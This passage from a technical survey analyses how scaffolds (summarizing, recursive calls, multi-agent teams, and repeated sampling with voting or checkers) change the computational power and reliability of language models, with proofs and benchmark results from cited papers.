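A fixed transformer without such a scaffold may not be universal. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that a finite-precision transformer that can read its entire input and chain of thought, however long they get, cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length. For example, 1 + 1 + … + 1 has a different answer for each number of terms, but in a finite-precision network the position codes eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round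 to zero.

With unlimited precision, the difficulty is that a single token has less and less influence as the text grows. Suppose a network has L layers, and one token of an n-token text changes, other than the last. Qiao and colleagues proved that the network's scores for the next token then change by at most

C · (ln n)^(L − 1) / n,

where C depends on the network but not on the text. Attention scores in a fixed network stay within fixed limits, so at position j no single token can get more than about 1/j of the attention. After the first layer, the change at position j is therefore at most a constant times 1/j. The next layer averages these changes over all positions. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like ln n, the result is about (ln n)/n, and every further layer can add another factor of ln n. (The hard attention in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof avoids this limit because it can give all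 its weight to one position.)

Two long expressions can differ in one digit and have different answers, so at some point the model has to write different tokens for them. Up to that point the two texts differ only in that digit, so the model's scores for the next token are almost the same. The winning token can therefore be only slightly ahead of the runner-up, and its lead shrinks toward zero as the expressions get longer. No fixed transformer of this kind can do arithmetic at every length while keeping this lead above a fixed minimum.

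When a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the correct token needs only a tiny lead. For such models, Qiao and colleagues proved that, under two main conditions, training has zero probability of finding weights that work at every length. Training must not favor any exact setting of the weights, and the number of acceptable chains of thought must grow slowly with the input. Whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without such conditions is still an open question.

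For deep networks, the bound takes effect only at lengths far beyond any real text. With 60 layers and C = 1, it falls below 1 only when the text exceeds about 10¹⁵⁰ tokens. The bound therefore can't explain why a real model makes mistakes on an expression that fits in its context window.

The paper's positive result uses a memory and four simple tools, which find a piece of text, replace it, check whether to stop and extract the final output. The memory contains a Turing machine's tape, with the machine's state written next to the current cell. In each cycle, one transformer decides whether to continue. A tool then cuts out the few symbols around the current cell, a second transformer applies the machine's rule to them, and another tool puts the result back. Simulating a machine that runs for t steps takes at most t + 1 cycles.

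This works with finite precision because the transformer that applies the rules only processes a short text. Here, too, that transformer mainly looks up rules. Its weights contain the machine's rule table, with a separate unit for each combination of state and symbol, while the tools are the same for every machine. A single transformer can do both jobs if an extra symbol in the prompt indicates which one to do.

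### The arithmetic experiment

Qiao and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Without the scaffold, the model had to solve the whole expression in one reply. With it, the model chose an operator, a tool fetched the two numbers next to it, a separate model call calculated the result, and another tool wrote it back. At 30 operators, the scaffold raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

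| Result for GLM-4.5-Air, all lengths | Single reply | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| Wrong order of operations or wrong arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
| Invalid format or reply cut off | 11 | 90 |

The scaffold reduced mathematical errors by almost two-thirds but caused more failures of format and length. It also had a much larger token budget, with about 60 calls of up to 512 tokens each for an expression with 30 operators, compared with at most 1,024 tokens for the single reply. Few of GLM-4.5-Air's single replies failed because of the limit or the format, so the limit probably does not explain most of the gap. However, a longer reply might have let the model check its work.

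The experiment supports breaking long calculations into short ones, but it does not test the theorems, which concern arbitrarily long inputs. The task also did not need a language model, since an ordinary program produced the reference answers.

### Scaffolds that can run code

Cui and colleagues set aside scaffolds that can run arbitrary programs, for example in Python, because these make any system Turing-complete. The "model" could be a fixed piece of text, such as a program that reads the task as a description of a Turing machine and simulates it. When the scaffold runs this program, the system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

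In practice, code execution matters because it makes computation fast and reliable. In the cups task with a million swaps, a model that writes out the order of the cups after each swap needs a million tokens, and even a tiny error rate per swap would spoil the result. With code execution, the model only has to get a program of perhaps a hundred tokens right, and the computer then performs the swaps in about a second with practically no errors.

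A model that can't turn a task description into a correct procedure gains little from a Python tool, even though the tool makes the system universal. Code also helps less when the individual steps require judgment, such as deciding whether each of a thousand letters contains a complaint.

### What to compare instead

Each of these systems is Turing-complete, but the rules of the simulated machine come from a different place each time.

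| System | Where the rules are | What the model does in each call |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-U-PaLM with a store (Schuurmans) | 15 prompts | chooses between two replies in its prompt |
| Llama 4 with a moving window (Lewandowski and colleagues) | the system prompt | finds a pair of symbols in a list |
| Random network with a learned code (Lewandowski and colleagues) | at least partly the code | combines two vectors |
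| 4-gram model (Schuurmans and colleagues) | its table | looks up a pair of symbols |
| Transformer with memory and tools (Qiao and colleagues) | the weights | applies one rule to a few symbols |
| Any model with Python (Cui and colleagues) | the program | possibly nothing |

A useful comparison has to include the number of steps and calls, the memory, the reliability of each step, and what the scaffold's author supplied. A model given the complete procedure for a task has to follow instructions, while a model given only the goal has to work out the procedure itself. Even if the two systems reach the same score, it is evidence of different abilities in the two models.

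Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a trained model differs from a random network in its programmability, meaning how easy it is to get the computation one wants. They had to train a special code on every rule to use the random network. With Llama 4, they could describe the task in English, list the rules and revise the wording. This difference is important, and it fits the history of these proofs. Flan-U-PaLM needed terse prompts with simplified conditions in 2023, whereas later models could follow a list of about two thousand rules.

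The paper goes too far, however, in arguing that language models fail published tests because of poor prompting and not computational limits. Its theorem guarantees that some prompt works if the scaffold provides the moving window and unlimited storage and steps. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that has to answer in one forward pass or within 50,000 tokens. The prompt that works may also have to contain the entire solution. One could use the same reasoning to blame every failure of the 4-gram table on its input.

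Programmability is more useful to measure. One could give several models the same scaffold and budget, then compare how much instruction each needs to perform a task reliably. For the 4-gram table, someone would have to work out every step and translate it into symbols, while a strong model might need one sentence.

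## Calling the model on subproblems

A summarizing scaffold keeps everything the model still needs in a single text. A scaffold can also use recursion, where the model passes part of a problem to a copy of itself that works in a new context and returns only its answer. In theory, if copies can call further copies to any depth, recursion lets a model solve much harder problems than summarizing does with a context window of the same size.

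### Calls, returns and the stack

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) defines the simplest scaffold of this kind. The model writes until it completes a call or a return, which it encloses in special markers.

- After a call, the scaffold sets the current context aside and starts a new one that contains only the text of the call.
- After a return, the scaffold deletes the current context and appends the answer to the context that made the call. The model then continues from there.

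The run ends when the original context returns. The suspended contexts form a stack, and only the one on top can resume. None of them are in the model's context window while it works on a subproblem, so the scaffold can keep them on disk. PENCIL also allows nested subtasks, but it leaves the text of every unfinished task in the window.

One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about five scientists who each decide whether to join a project. The task is to say whether all of these conditions can hold:

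1. Alice joins or Carol does not.
2. Alice does not join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice does not join or Carol does not.
5. Carol does not join or Eve does not.

In this example the scaffold also shows the puzzle in every context and leaves a note of each subproblem in the context that called it. A short version of the search looks like this:

| Suspended contexts | Active context | What the model works out | Action |
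|---|---|---|---|
| none | whole puzzle | no single decision is forced | call "Alice joins" |
| whole puzzle | Alice joins | condition 2 requires Carol | call "Alice and Carol join" |
| whole puzzle; Alice joins | Alice and Carol join | condition 4 fails | return "no" |
| whole puzzle | Alice joins | without Carol, condition 2 fails | return "no" |
| none | whole puzzle | Alice cannot join | call "Alice stays out" |
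| whole puzzle | Alice stays out | conditions 1 and 3 contradict each other | return "no" |
| none | whole puzzle | both options have failed | return "no" |

With n people, the search may have to try 2ⁿ combinations, but the stack never holds more than n + 1 contexts. Each context contains only the puzzle, some decisions and a few results.

### What depth adds

Let S(n) be the greatest length of any one context, including the input, so that S(n) is at least n. The depth is the largest number of contexts on the stack at one time. Ignoring constant factors, Yang and colleagues prove the following hierarchy:

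| Depth | Can solve everything in | Can solve nothing beyond | With polynomial contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no calls) | time S(n) | time of about S(n)² | P |
| any constant above 1 | memory S(n) | memory S(n) | PSPACE |
| unlimited | time exponential in S(n) | time exponential in S(n) | EXPTIME |

The first row restates Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds for a plain chain of thought. The second row matches what a summarizing scaffold can do, and two contexts are enough. The inner context simulates a Turing machine, one token per step. When it gets too long, it returns a summary in the form of an unfinished call. The outer context only completes that call, which starts a new inner context from the summary. No constant depth can achieve more, because an ordinary machine could store all the contexts at once in memory proportional to S(n).

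P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, so deep recursion is more powerful than a plain chain of thought when both use contexts of polynomial length. Its advantage over summaries depends on PSPACE being different from EXPTIME, which nobody has proved. The paper's abstract calls this advantage strict without mentioning the condition.

### Following an exponentially long computation

A machine that runs for 2^S steps may fill far more tape than a context of length S can hold. But the number of a step or a cell takes only about S bits to write, so a question about the tape can fit in the context. The proof builds the whole simulation from such questions.

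Suppose the question is what symbol cell 3 contains after step 5. The model first calls itself to find out where the machine's head was after step 4. If the head was at another cell, step 5 did not change cell 3, so the model calls itself to find out what cell 3 contained after step 4. If the head was at cell 3, the model calls itself to get the machine's state and the symbol in cell 3 after step 4, then looks up what the machine writes in that case. In the earlier example of a machine that adds 1 to 011, the state was "carry" and the symbol was 1, so step 5 wrote a 0. Questions about step 0 need no further calls, because the answers are in the input.

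A second proof works like analyzing a game. A position is winning if at least one move leads to a losing position for the opponent, so the model can evaluate a position by calling itself on each possible next position. Each context holds one position and a few results, however long the game lasts. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that evaluating such trees of alternating choices, with positions of size S, can solve any problem solvable in time exponential in S.

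The scaffold saves context but needs much more storage and running time. In the simulation, the stack can become as deep as the number of simulated steps, so the scaffold may have to store an exponential amount of text outside the window. The model also answers the same questions repeatedly. According to the paper's bound, the number of calls can grow fourfold with each simulated step, and at that rate 20 steps would take about a trillion calls. For a machine that runs for 2^S steps, the running time is doubly exponential in S. Saving every answer for reuse could reduce this to a single exponential, but the basic model has nowhere to save them.

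This kind of recursion doesn't help with inputs too long for the window either. The first context contains the whole input, so in the two-strings task the strings have to fit in the window before the model can make any calls.

### A limit for more elaborate scaffolds

Besides managing a stack, real scaffolds rewrite prompts, combine several models and run tools. Yang and colleagues therefore consider systems with any fixed set of models, tools and deterministic control programs, where the control programs can start new runs of themselves or each other. In one example, one program writes proofs and another checks them. If the checker finds a proof incomplete, it calls the proof writer on each missing part.

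If no single run stores more than L symbols, with L at least the length of the input, a system that calls the model on subproblems can solve only problems solvable in time exponential in L. If the depth of nested calls is also constant, it can solve only problems solvable in memory proportional to L. The simple call-and-return scaffold already reaches both limits, so a more sophisticated control program can't compute asymptotically more with the same depth and context length.

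To prove the time limit, we fill in a table. A run can start from at most exponentially many texts of length up to L, and since the system is deterministic, each text has at most one answer. The table has one row per text, with every answer initially blank. On each pass through the table, we simulate the run for each row and look up the results of any calls in the table. If a run needs an answer that is still blank, its own row stays blank for now. Each pass either fills in at least one new answer or shows that no more can be filled in, so the number of passes is at most the number of rows. Each simulated run takes at most exponential time, because a program with L symbols of storage would otherwise loop forever. The total time is a product of exponentials, which is still exponential in L.

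The limit depends on the models and tools used. A query counts as one step however much computation the tool does, so a tool that solves very hard problems raises the limit for the whole system. The proof also assumes that each tool always gives the same reply to the same text. A file system violates this assumption because its replies depend on what the model saved earlier. An agent with unlimited files can therefore exceed the limit, just as small models with an external memory can be Turing-complete.

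Since the theorem is about growth rates, it does not imply that all recursive scaffolds perform equally well.

### Satisfiability puzzles and 4×4 Go

Yang and colleagues tested whether models can learn to use calls and returns by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, on records of a solver working through puzzles like the one about the scientists. The training puzzles had up to 30 conditions. The researchers then tested the model on 100 puzzles of each difficulty, and the hard ones had 31 to 50 conditions.

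| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, fine-tuned to use recursion | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B, prompted | 65.1% | 58.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This comparison can't show how much recursion contributed. The small model was trained on the solving procedure, while the larger ones only received a prompt, and their scores come from an earlier study. A better baseline would be the same 3B model, fine-tuned to write out the same search in one context. On hard puzzles, the model did clearly better than chance but still got 36 out of 100 wrong. In theory, these puzzles don't need deep recursion, because satisfiability is in PSPACE and summaries would be enough.

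The researchers controlled their second experiment better. They used an exact solver to determine whether the player to move could force a win in 4×4 Go positions. They then converted the solver's proofs into three formats and trained the same small transformer, with about 3.2 million weights, from scratch on each.

| Format | Trace accuracy, typical searches | Trace accuracy, longer searches | Longest active context, typical searches |
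|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 tokens |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 tokens |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 tokens |

Trace accuracy is demanding because it counts a position only if the model predicts every token of the solver's search correctly. It is also lenient because the model predicts each token from the correct earlier text instead of its own output, so its mistakes cannot accumulate.

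The researchers also let the models generate whole searches, on 256 positions whose searches were of typical length. All three formats gave the right final answer at least 96% of the time. When the search also had to be valid, the recursive format reached 96.9%, compared with 90.6% for PENCIL and 81.6% for a plain chain. The researchers did not report this test for longer searches, so the 38.5% does not measure how often the model can complete a long search unaided.

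The recursive model's advantage on longer searches probably comes from the size of the contexts. The average chain of thought grew from 677 tokens in training to 6,956 in the test, so the plain model had to work with much longer texts than it was trained on. For the recursive model, it was mostly the number of contexts that grew, from 35 per search to about 316.

### Keeping the prompt in a programming environment

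In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) use recursion to handle inputs too long for the context window. Their scaffold loads the prompt into a Python session as a variable. The model receives only a short description that includes the prompt's length, its opening words and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code, and the scaffold runs it and returns a shortened version of the printed output.

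The code can also call a language model on any piece of text. Suppose the prompt is a list of 3,000 questions, and the task is to count the ones about a place. The main model can write a loop that sends the questions to another model in batches of 50, collects the labels and adds them up. This takes 60 calls, but the main model only has to write a few lines of code. If it had to write out each call, as in many other scaffolds, thousands of calls would quickly fill its context window. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than any single reply.

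The paper numbers depth differently from Yang and colleagues. At depth 0, the model has the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls have their own Python sessions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. The CodeQA benchmark contains questions about software repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to label nearly every entry in a list and aggregate the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

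| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarizing | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
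| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its 272,000-token window. Keeping the prompt outside the window was enough to solve most of this benchmark. The method scored 88 without calling the model on subproblems, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent given the prompt in a file, scored slightly higher than every recursive version.

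Calls mattered most on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose from 43.9 to 76.0 as depth increased, though that benchmark has only 20 questions. CodeQA and OOLONG have 50 tasks each, so their differences between depths 1, 2 and 3 are a few tasks at most.

At depth 1, the average cost per task ranged from $0.11 on CodeQA to $0.99 on BrowseComp-Plus. On OOLONG it was $0.43, about three times the cost of GPT-5 alone. The median run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few expensive runs, in which the model had difficulty finding an answer, raised the average.

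Deeper recursion worked less well for Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model whose OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to errors in the code that Qwen3-Coder writes, which spread when the models it calls also have to write code. They also had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt because it otherwise made thousands of calls for basic tasks. After Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the scaffold, it improved by a median of 28% across the four benchmarks.

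The method can also help when the input is short but the reasoning is long. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems with many interdependent parts, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6%, or to 65.6% with hints on how to divide the problem. Without the hints, the chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, while the mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The gain in chess may come more from Python than from recursion, since an ordinary program can analyze chess positions without a language model.

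### How much of the gain comes from recursion

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple repeated most of these tests in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026). With GPT-5, the version without calls did better on CodeQA (65.2% against 59.5%) and BrowseComp-Plus (89.7% against 86.0%) but slightly worse on OOLONG. With Qwen3-Coder, calls improved all three scores by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement over the plain model came from letting it explore the prompt with code. On inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens, the recursive scaffold often did worse than giving the model the text directly.

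The Apple researchers conclude that recursion is not the main reason the method works. The original results also suggest this for searching through documents and code. But the Apple researchers left out OOLONG-Pairs, the benchmark on which recursive calls had helped GPT-5 most, so their conclusion may not extend to tasks that require a judgment about every pair of entries.

A smaller replication shows how easily such scores can mislead. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two other models on 20 OOLONG tasks each. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0% without the scaffold to 42.1% at depth 1. But according to an appendix, in an early run the plain model found the answers and scored 0% because it gave them in the wrong format. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% without the scaffold to 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2.

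Wang also tested a simple search for a number hidden in a long text. Without the scaffold, DeepSeek solved all 20 cases in an average of 3.6 seconds. With the scaffold at depth 2, it took 344.5 seconds and solved 70%. The text referred to "magic numbers", and in one case the model listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of using the text. With only 20 tasks and one run per setting, small differences could be due to chance, but the slowdown is far too large for that.

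Later scaffolds combine recursion with other features. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) let a coding agent write programs that start other full agents, each with its own files and tools. With GPT-5 throughout, this scaffold scored 81.4% on a larger set of OOLONG tasks, compared with 71.8% for OpenAI's Codex agent. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a rise from 30% to 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. Their scaffold also stores memories, skills and prompts from earlier attempts, so the rise can't be credited to recursion alone.

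Summarizing context remains competitive for programming. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of managing context, including Zhang and colleagues' scaffold, using Qwen3.6-27B with a 32,000-token context. Codex-style summarization was the strongest existing method on one set of programming tasks.

### Teams of models

A scaffold can also run many calls at once. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) analyzes teams of w models, called agents, that split an input of length N equally. At each step, an agent writes a token for itself or sends one to other agents, and a manager gives the final answer. The analysis separates total work from serial depth.

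A team never reduces the total work by more than a constant factor, because a single agent with room for the whole input could take every member's turn in sequence. A team can reduce the waiting time, but only if its members communicate enough. If a fixed number of messages suffices for any team size and input size, a single agent can solve the task on its own in a fixed number of steps.

Ignoring constant factors, three tasks illustrate the possibilities:

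| Task | Depth with w agents | Messages | Benefit of a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one entry in a list | constant | constant | room for a longer input |
| Cups | N/w + log w | w | less waiting, room for a longer input |
| Make k lookups, each based on the last | k | k | room for a longer input |

In the cups task, 32 agents can share a list of 1,024 swaps. Each agent merges its 32 swaps into a single rearrangement, and the team then merges the results in pairs over five rounds. This takes about 37 rounds instead of 1,024. A question like "Who is the boss of George's friend?" has no such shortcut, because the team has to identify the friend before anyone can look up the boss. The lower bounds behind the table assume attention heads that retrieve a single position. They also apply to softmax attention at a fixed precision because, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note, such networks can't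 compute anything beyond what single-position attention can.

Agents are also far more powerful when they exchange messages than when they only vote. Suppose each agent reads a whole string of N bits, writes a chain of thought whose length is proportional to log N, and votes on whether the number of 1s is even. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the number of voters needed grows exponentially in some power of N. If the agents can exchange messages, N of them can solve the task at the same depth. In an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, merging partial results also beat voting on this task, especially for long strings.

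*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a different argument, in favor of using a single agent. It compares an agent that sees the full context C with a team whose last member sees only messages M. The team derives M from C, so M cannot contain more information about the correct answer than C does. An ideal single agent could always produce the same messages itself and then answer as the team would.

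This argument is about information, but a model can have information without being able to use it. A list of swaps fully determines the final order of the cups, but a single forward pass probably can't work out that order for lists of every length. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) adds that such arguments depend on an agent staying equally accurate as its context fills up. If accuracy falls, a crowded context hurts a single agent, while splitting the work among a team loses whatever their messages leave out. The paper measured both losses for one model on a task of reconciling financial records, and used them to calculate how long the task must be before a series of agents, each doing five steps, should do better than one agent.

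## Sampling, voting and checking

A scaffold can also call the model many times on the same problem or step and pick a reply by vote or with a checker. Repeated calls can make a rare success likely and a fairly reliable step very reliable, but they don't lengthen the model's chain of computation.

### Many short chains and one long one

Suppose a scaffold runs a model for a single forward pass n² times on an input of length n, then returns the more common of two possible answers. Each pass is a constant-depth circuit, so the whole procedure can be built as n² copies of that circuit side by side, with their outputs connected to one majority gate and the random numbers used for sampling as extra inputs. The combined circuit has polynomially many gates and is only one level deeper than a single pass, so it is still in TC0. Voting over single passes therefore can't solve the cups task at every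 length, unless TC0 equals NC1.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved a similar result for short chains of thought. In their task, a graph has two separate parts, and the model must say which of two points is connected to a given starting point. If TC0 does not contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing as the graphs grow. A single chain of polynomial length solves the task.

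In a simplified model used to study longer chains, each step looks up the neighbors of one point. If the network consists of two paths of length 100, a chain with 99 lookups always finds the answer. A chain with at most 49 lookups is right exactly half the time, so its vote is no better than a coin flip.

The gap can be large even when the shorter chains could reach the goal. In another network, the route passes d junctions, each offering a path of length m and one of length 2m, with nothing to show which is shorter. A chain with somewhat more than 2md lookups almost always succeeds. A chain with fewer than about 1.5md has to pick the shorter path at well over half the junctions, and the chance of that falls exponentially with d, so a vote needs exponentially many such chains.

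Real transformers can attend to many points at once, and Mirtaheri and colleagues give only heuristic reasons for limiting each step to one lookup. But they found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on the task and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where making up for slightly shorter chains sometimes took many more of them.

In experiments on other tasks, sometimes a single long chain of thought did better and sometimes several independent samples did. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks that require executing many steps. Voting over short replies helped only slightly, and much less than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, several independent chains did better than one chain that the researchers had forced to continue, with the same budget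 of 16,000 tokens. The results are compatible, because making a model continue after it has finished does not necessarily add steps that the problem needs.

### One success in many tries

If a single try succeeds with probability p, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of succeeding on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k = 300 tries succeeds is about 95%. Researchers call this chance coverage, or pass@k. Repeated sampling can make success nearly certain on a task the model almost always fails in one try, which is why the number of tries matters in tests for dangerous capabilities.

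In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one try each, and 56% at least once with 250 tries each. The best system at the time solved 43% with one try each.

Coverage grows more slowly than it would if all problems were equally hard. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of success, 250 tries would have solved practically all of them, but some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives another example from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. On average, Llama 3 8B solves a problem in 27% of tries. With equally hard problems, ten tries would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

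Newer models still gain from extra tries. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 4, where agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Going from one try to five raised the score by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A user gets this benefit only if there is a way to identify a successful try.

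### Choosing an answer

The simplest way to choose an answer is by vote, which works when answers are easy to compare, as numbers are. With enough samples, the winner is almost always the model's most likely answer. Voting therefore makes a model almost always right on a question it answers correctly 40% of the time, provided the rest of its answers are spread over many wrong ones. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer almost always wins. On MATH, voting raises Llama 3 8B's accuracy to at most about 43%, although its coverage reaches 98% with enough samples.

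A checker can find a correct answer even if it is rare among the samples. Some checkers almost never make mistakes. For example, a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and anyone can test whether a password opens a file. But for many tasks, the only checkers are tests that cover only some of the possible inputs, or a language model that judges the answers. As *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out, these checkers accept some wrong answers.

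Iyengar calculates how much such errors matter. Suppose the checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the scaffold submits a random answer from those accepted. A single try then produces an accepted answer with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and with N tries the chance of submitting a right answer is

(tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the limit is tp/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. Take p = 0.01 again, and suppose the checker accepts every right answer.

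| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |

Even a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers halves the success rate here, because there are 99 wrong answers for every right one. The checker has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer.

Asking a model judge repeatedly removes only some of its errors. If it prefers a particular wrong answer to the right one in 60% of comparisons, more comparisons make the wrong answer more likely to win. Buvanesh and colleagues measured this in two open-weight models judging their own answers in mathematics, programming and puzzles. More judging made the rankings more consistent, but they estimate that 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error comes from such systematic mistakes. Even with their best method, the accuracy of the chosen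 answer leveled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 candidates was correct.

Different judges often make the same mistakes too. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Voting among judges lowers the limit tp/s if it increases f by a larger factor than t, which happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

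*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing among candidate programs, using the same candidates for each. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems.

| Method | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three programs, chosen by a model judge | 376 |
| The same, but using the first available program if the judge fails to choose | 437 |
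| Three programs, chosen by running the public examples | 453 |

The judge did poorly largely because the scaffold submitted nothing when the judge returned no usable choice. Running the examples was the most accurate method. It also reduced the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model, because it needed no extra model calls. Switching models helped even more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of the 100 problems in one attempt, at an average cost of 1.3 cents.

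### Errors over a thousand steps

In a long task, a scaffold can use voting at every step. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Without voting, a run succeeds with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

The scaffold can make three independent calls for each step and take the majority answer. In the worst case, all wrong replies agree, so the step is right only if at least two of the three calls are right. With p = 0.99, the chance of this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 0.9997, and all 1,000 steps succeed with probability 0.74.

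| Calls per step | Chance that a step is right | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 99.97% | 74% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99% |

Repeating the entire run would take about 69,000 runs, or 69 million calls, for a 95% chance of at least one without errors, and the scaffold would still need a checker to find it. Voting on each step takes 3,000 or 5,000 calls because it corrects a mistake before the next step can build on it.

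This calculation assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that every call gets wrong, while other errors are still independent. The model's average accuracy can still be 99%, but no number of votes can raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps above 0.999^1000, or 37%. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version of this error model, in which a shared failure raises every voter's error rate.

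Using different models doesn't make errors independent either. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time, but the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and voting was less than 91% accurate. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the correlations it measured between models to calculate the effect of adding voters that are each right 80% of the time. Even a committee of unlimited size would make 21% to 90% as many errors as one voter, an error rate of 4% to 18%.

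The assumption that any mistake ruins the run can be too pessimistic, because an agent may notice and correct a mistake, although in practice agents often don't. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that long runs fail mainly because the first error goes unnoticed, and less because errors are frequent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate checking step doesn't help if it approves everything, and in 44 runs the checking step approved wrong work.

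### A million moves with a vote on each

In the best-known test of voting on every step, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the MAKER scaffold to the Towers of Hanoi (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time could reliably solve the puzzle in a single reply only up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves.

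MAKER makes separate calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold keeps asking until one reply is k votes ahead of every other. If only one wrong reply competes with the right one, the lead changes by one with each vote, and the right reply wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

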